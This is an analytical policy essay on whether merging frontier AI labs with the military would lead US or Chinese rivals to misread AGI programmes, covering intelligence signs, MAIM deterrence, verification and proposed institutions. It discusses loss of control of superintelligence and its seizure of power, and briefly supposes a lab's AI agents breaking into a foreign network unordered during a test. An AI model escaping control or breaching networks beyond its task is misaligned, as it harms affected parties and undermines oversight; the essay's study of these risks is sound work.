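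The objection is much stronger if the rival mainly fears that the lab will lose control of superintelligence. Knowing a lab's owners and customers helps a rival judge who would benefit from its model, but barely helps it judge whether the lab can control the model. A government that thought superintelligence was likely to escape its makers' control would want to stop a private lab as much as a military one, so a merger would give it little new reason to attack.

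## What rivals can see, and how the United States and China read each other

A foreign intelligence service has to infer an AI project's purpose from its buildings, purchases, products and people. A merger between a lab and the armed forces changes what the service can infer from each of these.

| Sign | What it shows about an ordinary lab | After a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre size and power | How much computing the lab could do | Still visible, but some capacity serves secret users |
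| Chip purchases | How fast that capacity will grow | Classified budgets can hide some purchases |
| Computing time withheld from customers | How much goes into research and training | Military work offers another explanation |
| Researchers who stop publishing | A sensitive project, if silence is unusual | Clearance rules silence people anyway |
| Release schedules | How far private models may be ahead of public ones | The best model may never go on sale |
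| Human sources | Plans, results and motives | Harder to recruit, but better informed |
| Official statements | Declared aims | Officials have more to conceal |

### Buildings, chips and computing time

AI data centres are hard to hide because they give off much heat. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the power capacity of American sites from permits, company statements and satellite images of their cooling equipment. An intelligence agency with better satellites can presumably do at least as well. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney warn that states might conceal data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier facilities are too large and too hot to bury easily. A merger would not hide the buildings, but rivals could infer from their size only an upper limit on what a lab could train.

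Rivals can learn a little more from electricity use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power demand rises and falls sharply. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA described these swings in 2025, along with ways to smooth them out to protect the grid. A sensor near a substation might therefore distinguish training from ordinary customer traffic, at least until operators smooth the demand. But it would probably miss an intelligence recursion, the activity rivals fear most, in which thousands of AI agents would do AI research. Much of that work consists of running finished models, so its power use could look like heavy chatbot traffic.

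Chip purchases can lead a rival to overestimate or underestimate a country's AI progress. In AI Frontiers, political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. He also points to DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms let it use much less computing power than American labs did. The number of chips is also uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

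A rival could also estimate how much of a lab's computing doesn't serve customers by comparing the lab's total capacity with its sales and traffic. Labs already use much of their computing for their own work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Suppose a lab has 1,000 megawatts of capacity and its customers appear to use 400, which leaves 600 for research, training and idle machines. If the lab then merges with the military and officials say that secret users take 300, the rival could estimate that research, training and idle machines account for anywhere from 300 to 600 megawatts, depending on how much of the officials' claim it believes.

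### Researchers, releases and spies

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The silence was informative because physicists had published freely until shortly before. AI labs are already secretive, so a rival would learn more from a sudden change in what particular people do, such as a lab's specialists in automated research all ceasing to attend conferences. A new round of security clearances after a merger could also alert a rival.

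A foreign intelligence service can test a publicly released model, but such tests can't show how far ahead the lab's unreleased models are. A long delay between training and release is weak evidence of a hidden programme. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after extensive testing. A merged lab would have another innocent reason for delay, since officials may want to use a model before anyone else does. A rival could still watch for a growing gap between the lab's spending on training and the quality of the models it sells.

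Human sources can reveal motives, which satellites cannot. In his review for IAPS, Delaney expects American labs' security to be too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. What sources can reveal depends on their jobs, though. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI secrets, had copied files about chips and data centres, from which Beijing would not have learned much about American strategy. A merger would make recruitment harder, because staff would need clearances. But it would also create written orders, budgets and briefings that state the project's aims, and one spy with access to those could learn what years of satellite pictures had not shown.

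A checklist of signs can also mislead the intelligence service that uses it. In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for evidence that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers in London had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings and for unusual activity at blood banks. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, his colleagues did not believe the alarming details they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. A service ordered to look for a superintelligence bid would likewise find many apparent signs of one at any frontier lab.

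### Verification by agreement

States could learn much more if they let each other check their AI projects. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. These methods are meant to confirm that a lab is following an agreed rule without exposing its code or data. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet or still needs rigorous testing.

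Each approach becomes harder in a merged project. Security officials would have to allow a device designed partly to satisfy a foreign government to sit beside chips that process secret intelligence. They would also have to let cleared staff talk to inspectors, even though their clearances forbid them to disclose secrets. A lab could avoid some of these problems by doing its military work in a separate building and opening only the main training site to inspection. The rival would then want proof that nobody was training a frontier model in the closed building, but limits on that building's chips and power might be enough.

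### The dispute over MAIM

Critics of MAIM think that these gaps in visibility could ruin the whole scheme. Arnold's AI Frontiers essay identifies four problems:

- Computing power, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can detect it.
- Development takes place in many labs, and some of them work across several sites.
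- The spying that lets a state monitor a rival could also help it steal the rival's methods and speed up its own programme.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the threshold before superintelligence arrived. Wildeford and Delaney add that a rival can advance in small steps, none dramatic enough to justify an attack.

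Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could only detect through the inspections it is demanding. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see. This would also solve the problem of merged projects, because a rival would no longer need to know what a data centre was for. But it would stop a good deal of harmless AI development, a drawback MIRI accepts.

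RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues had warned that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that frightened states would attack too early even without MAIM. They say inspections and regular talks would reduce the risk. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also don't think deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and they note that no rival has tested the limit.

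This is a good reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the fear that a race creates. It does less to show that MAIM would be stable, because vague red lines work best when both sides can see roughly where they stand. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if a state hardens its AI projects against sabotage and refuses demands for openness, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A merged project would routinely do both because it holds military secrets, so their test would count ordinary military security as proof of a bid.

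Better security could weaken deterrence even if nobody misreads it. IAPS suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects. No defence ministry would accept that for a lab that held its war plans. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). A merger that hid American progress would probably lower the first estimate, and one that made that progress look more threatening could raise the second.

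Leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress may matter more than what their spies can prove. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that even if AI could never enable a disarming first strike, fear that a rival was close to one could prompt an attack. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a faster race might be safer if it were also more transparent. A merger might well speed up development, but it would reduce transparency, and her argument depends on having both speed and transparency.

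Two other RAND proposals are meant to make states less nervous about what they cannot see. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies on mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience.

### Executive Order 14434

The word "superintelligence" in official documents used to be one easily spotted sign of a superintelligence programme. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The old term remains in laws, and agencies do not have to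 alter earlier regulations or contracts.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the definition covers any machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. It therefore includes software that predicts when an army truck will need new brakes. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress that reflected what the latest systems can do.

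The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department research programme, shows how the change in wording looks from abroad. When Trump launched it in November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called it a national effort to use artificial intelligence in scientific research, joining the government's laboratories, supercomputers and data in one system. Ten months later, another White House fact sheet called it an initiative to use Super Intelligence, with more than $5 billion in announced funding. *Белый дом*, a Russian-language account of the second fact sheet on the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az, also says that the 2025 AI Action Plan set out measures to win the "SI race". The article uses *superintellekt*, the ordinary Russian word for superintelligence, so its readers can't tell the White House's term from the usual one. A Chinese translator would face the same difficulty, because *chaoji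 zhineng* is both the literal translation of "super intelligence" and the standard term for AI far beyond human ability.

A declared programme to build superintelligence would now look much like any other federal AI project on paper. Mondaq expects the new term to appear in procurement documents, so a tender for a "national Super Intelligence capability" could be for translation software. Anyone who does not know the definition would also read the Super Intelligence Force's mission, to keep America leading the world in Super Intelligence, as a bid to build superintelligence. The force's head, Jay Clayton, has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News (2026).

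Chinese intelligence analysts can read the definition, so the order is unlikely to cause a false alarm among specialists. They would judge a programme by its computing budget, the number of staff who need clearances, who keeps the weights and whether the lab may sell the result, rather than by its name. Laws and congressional papers that still say "artificial intelligence" would also help them. The risk is greater among politicians and generals who see only a translated headline. The order also makes it harder for Washington to reassure a rival that it is not building superintelligence, because the government now uses almost the same term for software as simple as a spam filter.

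### How Beijing reads American labs

Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important. He says they drew the same lesson from the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency. Triolo does not name or quote the analysts, so his account does not show how widely they share this view or what Chinese leaders believe.

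He mentions other facts that fit the same view in Beijing, such as a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board and lab leaders' comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons. An American may hear such a comparison as a plea for regulation, but a Chinese official who assumes that the labs and the government work closely together could hear it as a statement of national strategy. Triolo expects Beijing to treat the temporary restriction on Fable 5 as further evidence that the labs belong to a national security system, even though Washington presented it as a safety measure.

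This supports the idea that Beijing sees American labs as arms of the state, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing sees them as part of a superintelligence bid. The analysts' reported conclusion is about who has authority over a lab, and it has little bearing on whether the lab's next model could give the United States permanent dominance. Chinese scholars of military AI do list superintelligence among the long-term risks, Triolo writes. But IAPS notes that doubts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Someone with those doubts could regard a merged American lab as a dangerous arms supplier and still see no reason to sabotage its next training run.

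### How Washington reads Chinese labs

American officials often discuss Chinese AI in terms of military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. It is meant to let the armed forces and civilian science and industry draw on each other. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that Americans tended to mistake the policy's ambitions for its results. They also pointed out that Chinese planners had modelled the policy partly on the United States, where private companies had long worked for the armed forces.

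The strongest official claim about a frontier lab came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify the claims. That November, the Financial Times reported that the White House had accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, in a memo of helping the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation.

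Procurement records show military interest in these models. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and institutes won the most contracts, but many private companies and civilian universities also won some.

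A tender that names a model does not show that the model's developer took part. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so an army contractor can download one, adapt it and install it on a military network without contacting the developer. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, an American model that anyone could download, although Meta, its developer, prohibited military use.

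Better evidence of a merger would be a contract with the lab itself, its engineers working at a military site, or a model it had trained for the armed forces. Triolo writes that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. The US Commerce Department came closer to alleging such involvement in January 2025, when it restricted exports to Zhipu, another Chinese lab, which it said was supporting military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. On the public record, American labs have closer military ties, since several have signed contracts with the Pentagon and sent it engineers. But the Chinese government publishes much less about its armed forces, and nobody can sue it for the contracts under a freedom-of-information law, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring for Chinese labs than it would be for American ones.

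### Steering without ownership

The Cairo Review describes looser state steering of Chinese labs than American analysts often assume when they treat the labs as nationalized in all but name. State-owned enterprises, for example, build computing centres and buy AI services, while officials set standards and invite private companies into national projects. Labs that cooperate get chips and customers more easily, and their founders still run them.

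The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of NVIDIA's. The training run kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials had influenced a central technical decision at a private lab, but the lab could reverse it when training failed.

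The state also influences companies through their staff and through small shareholdings. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States. In 2021 a state fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. A state with only this kind of influence has to persuade or threaten managers whom a majority owner could simply dismiss, and it may be slower than an owner to learn what they are doing.

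Triolo thinks Beijing would take harder measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious disaster, or if war broke out over Taiwan. It might also do so if American labs crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies. Under that last condition, an American merger could lead to a Chinese one.

Beijing also lets its labs publish model weights for anyone to download. This is some evidence that China is not seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, since a government that wanted one would be unlikely to give rivals its best model. However, a lab could keep a stronger model unpublished.

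### If both sides already assume fusion

A formal merger between an American lab and the government would probably strengthen those in Beijing who argue for sabotage, even if many officials there already believed that the lab worked for the state. The merger might reveal little to those officials, and the lab's distance from the Pentagon might not affect how much they trusted it. Many may well hold this belief, since China's own companies have so little power to refuse the state. But officials in Beijing probably disagree with one another, and assuming that a government could use a lab is different from seeing it choose the lab's next training run.

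Mistaken assumptions of this kind have led to arms programmes before. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 but then built a huge secret programme inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that officially made civilian medicines. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, though the United States had in fact stopped. If China suspected an American bid for AGI, it might likewise start a rival programme before it considered sabotage.

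A different objection is that a merger would help foreign observers, because one central project is easier to watch than several companies. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and watching all of them would take many spies. The Manhattan Project was a single central project and one of the best guarded in the world, yet Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

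Centralization would certainly make a project easier to find, because moving the best researchers and most of the chips to one place would attract attention. Its purpose would be harder to understand, because staff would have clearances and the project might sell nothing to the public. A rival would also have no other labs in the country to compare it with. When several companies compete, one that stops releasing models while the others continue stands out. Centralization probably helps a state that is worried about missing a rival's project, but several labs with customers abroad are easier to interpret for a state trying to avoid a false alarm.

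### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Six months later, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The idea of talks on frontier models came up at the Beijing summit in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. Triolo expected such talks to be more useful for managing crises than for controlling AI, since Washington would suspect that any cooperation gave away technology and Beijing would suspect that safety rules held China back.

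The first results matched that expectation. After another summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, while China said only that it valued the American use of it. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported. Two days before the announcement, Trump's science adviser told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that might constrain innovation, according to Mondaq.

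An incident channel would be most useful when an AI system did something that looked like an attack. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. Beijing would find this easier to believe if the lab mainly sold to the public than if its engineers worked inside the NSA.

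## Proposals to merge, separate or share AGI development

How a country organises AGI development can make false alarms more or less likely. A good arrangement would keep military demand from determining what researchers train next and give rivals a reliable way to judge what the country is building. Most people who have proposed new institutions had other aims, such as beating China, spreading the profits or keeping AI under control.

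### A national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" (Washington Times, 2024). This was the Commission's first recommendation, and Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered* describes the stir it caused among AI policy researchers.

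The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. MeriTalk reported that the Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the work a "DX rating", the top grade in the American system of priority orders. The Pentagon could expect a say in the project's goals if it got the project chips and generators first, though the rating would not let it choose what the companies trained.

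Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, make a much fuller case, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Their best argument concerns security. A former special forces operator told them that someone could wreck a key component of a large data centre for under $20,000. The site's security chief thought the $2 billion facility would then sit idle for six months to a year during repairs. The labs cannot plan for such attacks alone because they do not know foreign agencies' methods. American agencies are also not allowed to spy on American companies, so Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence may at times know more than the US government about what a lab has achieved.

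One proposal would put the Energy Department in charge, but most of the specialists consulted for it thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. It therefore calls for a partnership in which the labs do the research. Investors would earn money from any models that were safe to sell, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI.

Military demand would still reach the project if a civilian department ran it. Harris and Harris want the project to work with offensive intelligence operations from the start. It would quickly use any new AI capability that could delay China. Security agencies would also help set the research agenda, because developers would use intelligence about Chinese projects to help choose which capabilities to build next.

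A rival would have little trouble recognising the project, because everyone Harris and Harris consulted on the point agreed that its energy use would be impossible to hide. The design therefore reduces the risk of a false alarm, but only because China would be seeing an actual bid for superintelligence. Harris and Harris expect China to respond with sabotage and a faster programme of its own, but argue that a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke the same response. That may be true in the final months, but before then a lab with foreign customers and private owners gives a rival some reason to wait.

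Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development and asks how to reduce the danger if it does. The project's leaders should keep checking how hard it is to make AI behave as intended. They should stay willing to give up the race, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She proposes seven safety features:

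- **Information escalation:** technical teams report dangerous capabilities at set times, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a warning list. Staff also get an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
- **Pause protocols:** both leaders and technical staff can stop the work, and it restarts only after a positive case for safety.
- **Board oversight:** Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems.
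- **Audit and risk monitoring:** one team checks how managers handle risk, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- **A geopolitics division:** specialists follow foreign projects and prepare for crises, including stolen weights, threats of attack and attempts to seize power at home.
- **A verification project:** engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, perhaps through features built into chips.
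- **A plan for automated research:** the board limits what AI systems may do as they take over more of the research.

The emergency channel has a precedent in CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

The board could stop a general from ordering a dangerous training run, but it would judge the run's safety rather than its military purpose, so it could approve a well-controlled cyber weapon. The verification project is the most useful feature for rivals, provided that there is a treaty to verify. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants leaders to plan how to use an AGI lead without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She admits this may prove impossible, and rivals would have to trust the plan before seeing any proof.

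### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is self-defeating. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They infer that a race would invite attack, make loss of control more likely and threaten democracy in the winning country. Katzke also co-wrote the forecast of soft nationalization.

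The assumption of decisive advantage is open to doubt. Katzke and Futerman say it requires a sudden leap in capability and a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. If progress were gradual, rivals could catch up or intervene. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject both the race and their account of its dangers, and still want the best AI for the armed forces. They acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore does little to restrain ordinary military demand.

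They think a country could race without risking war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win themselves. They dismiss the first case because a country with no competitors would have no reason to race. But a government might want to start early, before its rivals become interested. Doubts about superintelligence among influential people in China make this possible, although a declared national project would probably end those doubts. Keeping progress secret looks unrealistic, as Harris and Harris also found. If the rivals expect to win, the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

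If rivals can steal the project's results by spying, the country running it gains little from racing, but if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. This is a good argument against expecting a long, safe lead. However, the two dangers partly offset each other, because a government that can copy a model has less reason to bomb the data centre that made it.

The argument about losing control follows fairly well from the assumptions. A sudden leap would leave researchers little time to test their methods, and competition would tempt them to skip tests. Harris and Harris draw the opposite lesson, that a country needs a long lead so it can slow down near the end, but a lead would help only if rivals let the country keep it.

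A race to build superintelligence threatens democracy because whoever controlled the system could overpower the other branches of government. This is a stronger reason for voters to oppose a race than for leaders to avoid one, since a president who expected to control the system might not see that power as a drawback.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

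If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, so a government only needs to believe that *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

That figure depends a lot on how bad it is to be left behind. If the loser gets −50 instead of 0, restraint is worth 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*), and it beats racing only when *p* is above about 86 per cent. A state might well rate being at the mercy of a superintelligent rival that badly. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race is almost as deadly for both sides as losing is for one, so the scores for losing and racing should be close.

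Another of their examples requires even more trust. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war and the threat to democracy, both of which would make restraint more attractive.

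Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Either way, states would need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have no role yet in the economy. They recommend keeping the project's training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

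Their optimism about verification assumes that the state has kept the work separate. A lab that trains its next model, serves the public and supplies the Pentagon from the same data centres does not fit their description. A merger would therefore remove the conditions their optimism depends on, even if nobody had decided to race.

### Public ownership for civilian purposes

Some people on the left want governments to own AI so that the public controls it and shares the benefits. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed that the US government build some AI capacity of its own and regulate private providers more like utilities. They were also concerned about security, since a government that can build its own models depends less on a few companies. Publicly owned computers and models could also serve schools,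 hospitals and scientists whose work is unlikely to make much money.

In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model of this kind, Apertus, with published weights and documented training data. Foreign researchers can examine it in far more detail than they can a secret or commercial model.

Apertus was well below the frontier, however. A government with a publicly owned model as capable as Mythos would have good reasons not to publish its weights, so it would probably stop sharing them just when rivals most wanted them. Public ownership also removes one obstacle to military demand. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company. The director of a government lab would find it much harder to refuse a president, unless the law that created the lab barred it from military work.

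### Private companies with owners around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI development in companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares. In one version, a single American company leads the field, and no foreign country may own more than about 20 per cent of it. Some shares carry more votes than others. The US government still regulates the company but promises not to nationalize it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

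Bostrom wants to make it difficult, as well as illegal, for the government to seize the company. The company could spread its data centres across several countries. Some of those countries could hold digital keys to the American data centres, and these data centres would stop working if too many key-holders withdrew consent. Wealthy and powerful Americans would also own shares, so they would lose money if the government took over.

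Bostrom argues that the model is fairer than national ownership, which would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's people. It would also need less public money and could start with existing companies. Foreign governments could share in the profits instead of choosing between racing and sabotage. He does not expect this to make China abandon its own projects at present, but thinks it could make the race less urgent.

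Wide ownership could also limit military influence in a way he does not stress. If a Chinese state fund owned a fifth of a lab, the clearance rules would make the Pentagon demand strict barriers or use another lab. The lab would have to choose between its foreign investors and close military work. The Pentagon could still use the lab's public products, but it would be much less likely to help design them.

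Government pressure is the main weakness. Bostrom expects officials to want full access once AI becomes critical to national security, and he notes that they already have a great deal of control over private defence companies. He also thinks progress could be too rapid for ordinary regulation to keep up. His remedies include government representatives inside the company, a permanent oversight board or even a public-private partnership. Each would bring the company closer to the merged project that worries rivals.

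Share ownership helps outsiders judge a lab. Any foreign analyst could see from Anthropic's share-sale filing how little of its revenue came from government contracts. But a foreign shareholder would learn little about secret work, and a government's promise not to seize the lab is only as reliable as that government. A government can also cut off foreigners' access without changing a company's ownership, as the directive on Fable 5 did.

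### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies share the development of frontier AI. He takes as his example the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with contractors and money from allied countries. The partners would start with one jointly funded data centre and one frontier model, then expand if that went well. Later they could reserve the best new chips for the project, which would draw in the remaining private labs.

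Sharing AGI development among allies has practical advantages. Frontier data centres could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make the chips. A large joint lead would also give researchers more time to work on safety. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

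Allies could only weakly limit American military demand. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its partners, and compares their access to the AI project with the limited access that partners have to the F-35 fighter programme. The allies' main power would be to leave the project, which would matter if they took chips or essential equipment with them. Most partners would also be military allies and might want the same weapons.

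Rivals would probably learn more from an allied project than from a purely American one. Several governments and companies would need to know when a training run was due, how much computing power it would use and what tests the model had passed. They could pass an edited version of this information to Beijing. Belfield also argues that American leaders would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack, because they would have to win over their partners in secret.

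However, the project would unite most of China's strongest competitors and deny China the best chips. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened. Including allies might make an attack less likely, but it might also make the alliance's lead more frightening to China. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, largely because of spying. Bostrom raises a similar objection to an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva. Unlike physicists at CERN, AGI researchers might need to hide their results from one another.

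### A civilian agency

Another way to limit military influence is to give AGI development to a government agency outside the armed forces. The United States tried this approach with nuclear energy. After the Second World War, many scientists opposed a bill that would have let military officers keep a large role in the nuclear programme. Congress instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army in January 1947. Five civilians ran the Commission, and its first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had managed a public electricity agency. The Commission owned the reactors, the laboratories and the fissile material.

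The Atomic Energy Commission was under civilian control but still built nuclear weapons, because Congress had given it that job. A military committee told it what the armed forces wanted, and a military officer ran its weapons division. The American stockpile grew from 13 nuclear weapons in 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission could argue against building a weapon, but the president had the final say. In October 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950.

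Military demand also influenced the Commission's civilian work. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, also held a post at the Commission. His team adapted a reactor design intended for an aircraft carrier to build the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Reactors cooled by ordinary water, like those in submarines, came to dominate the industry. Similarly, a civilian agency could first train a general-purpose model for cyber operations and then base its public products on it.

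The Soviet Union knew that the Commission made bombs, so it had no reason to treat the agency as harmless. A civilian agency would be more reassuring if the law banned it from all military work, but even that might not be enough. NASA, a civilian agency, designed the Space Shuttle with a large cargo bay and broad wings partly to satisfy the air force, whose support it needed. Soviet analysts doubted that the Shuttle would save as much money as NASA claimed and suspected a hidden military purpose. Their suspicions helped persuade the Soviet government to build a similar spacecraft, Buran.

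A civilian AGI agency would need its own budget and a legal right to refuse military orders. The Pentagon could buy the agency's finished models on the same terms as other customers, but it could not request special features during training. It might start its own AGI project, and rivals would then have to watch both.

### Partial measures

Governments could reduce the overlap between military work and AGI development without creating a new institution. A lab and the Pentagon could declare a boundary between the classified copies of the lab's models and its main research. The lab would make each classified copy from a finished commercial model, and anything the copy learned from secret data would stay on the secret network. The people who design the lab's training runs would not work on military projects. The defence bill's proposed ban on training commercial models with government data would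 cover part of this boundary.

Other measures could support the boundary, at a cost to both sides:

| Measure | Cost to the military | Cost to the lab | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep secret data and lessons inside the classified copy | Faults may return in the next model | Less useful feedback | Little without an auditor |
| Put military computing in separate buildings | More money and idle chips | Less freedom to move work between sites | Location, size and power use |
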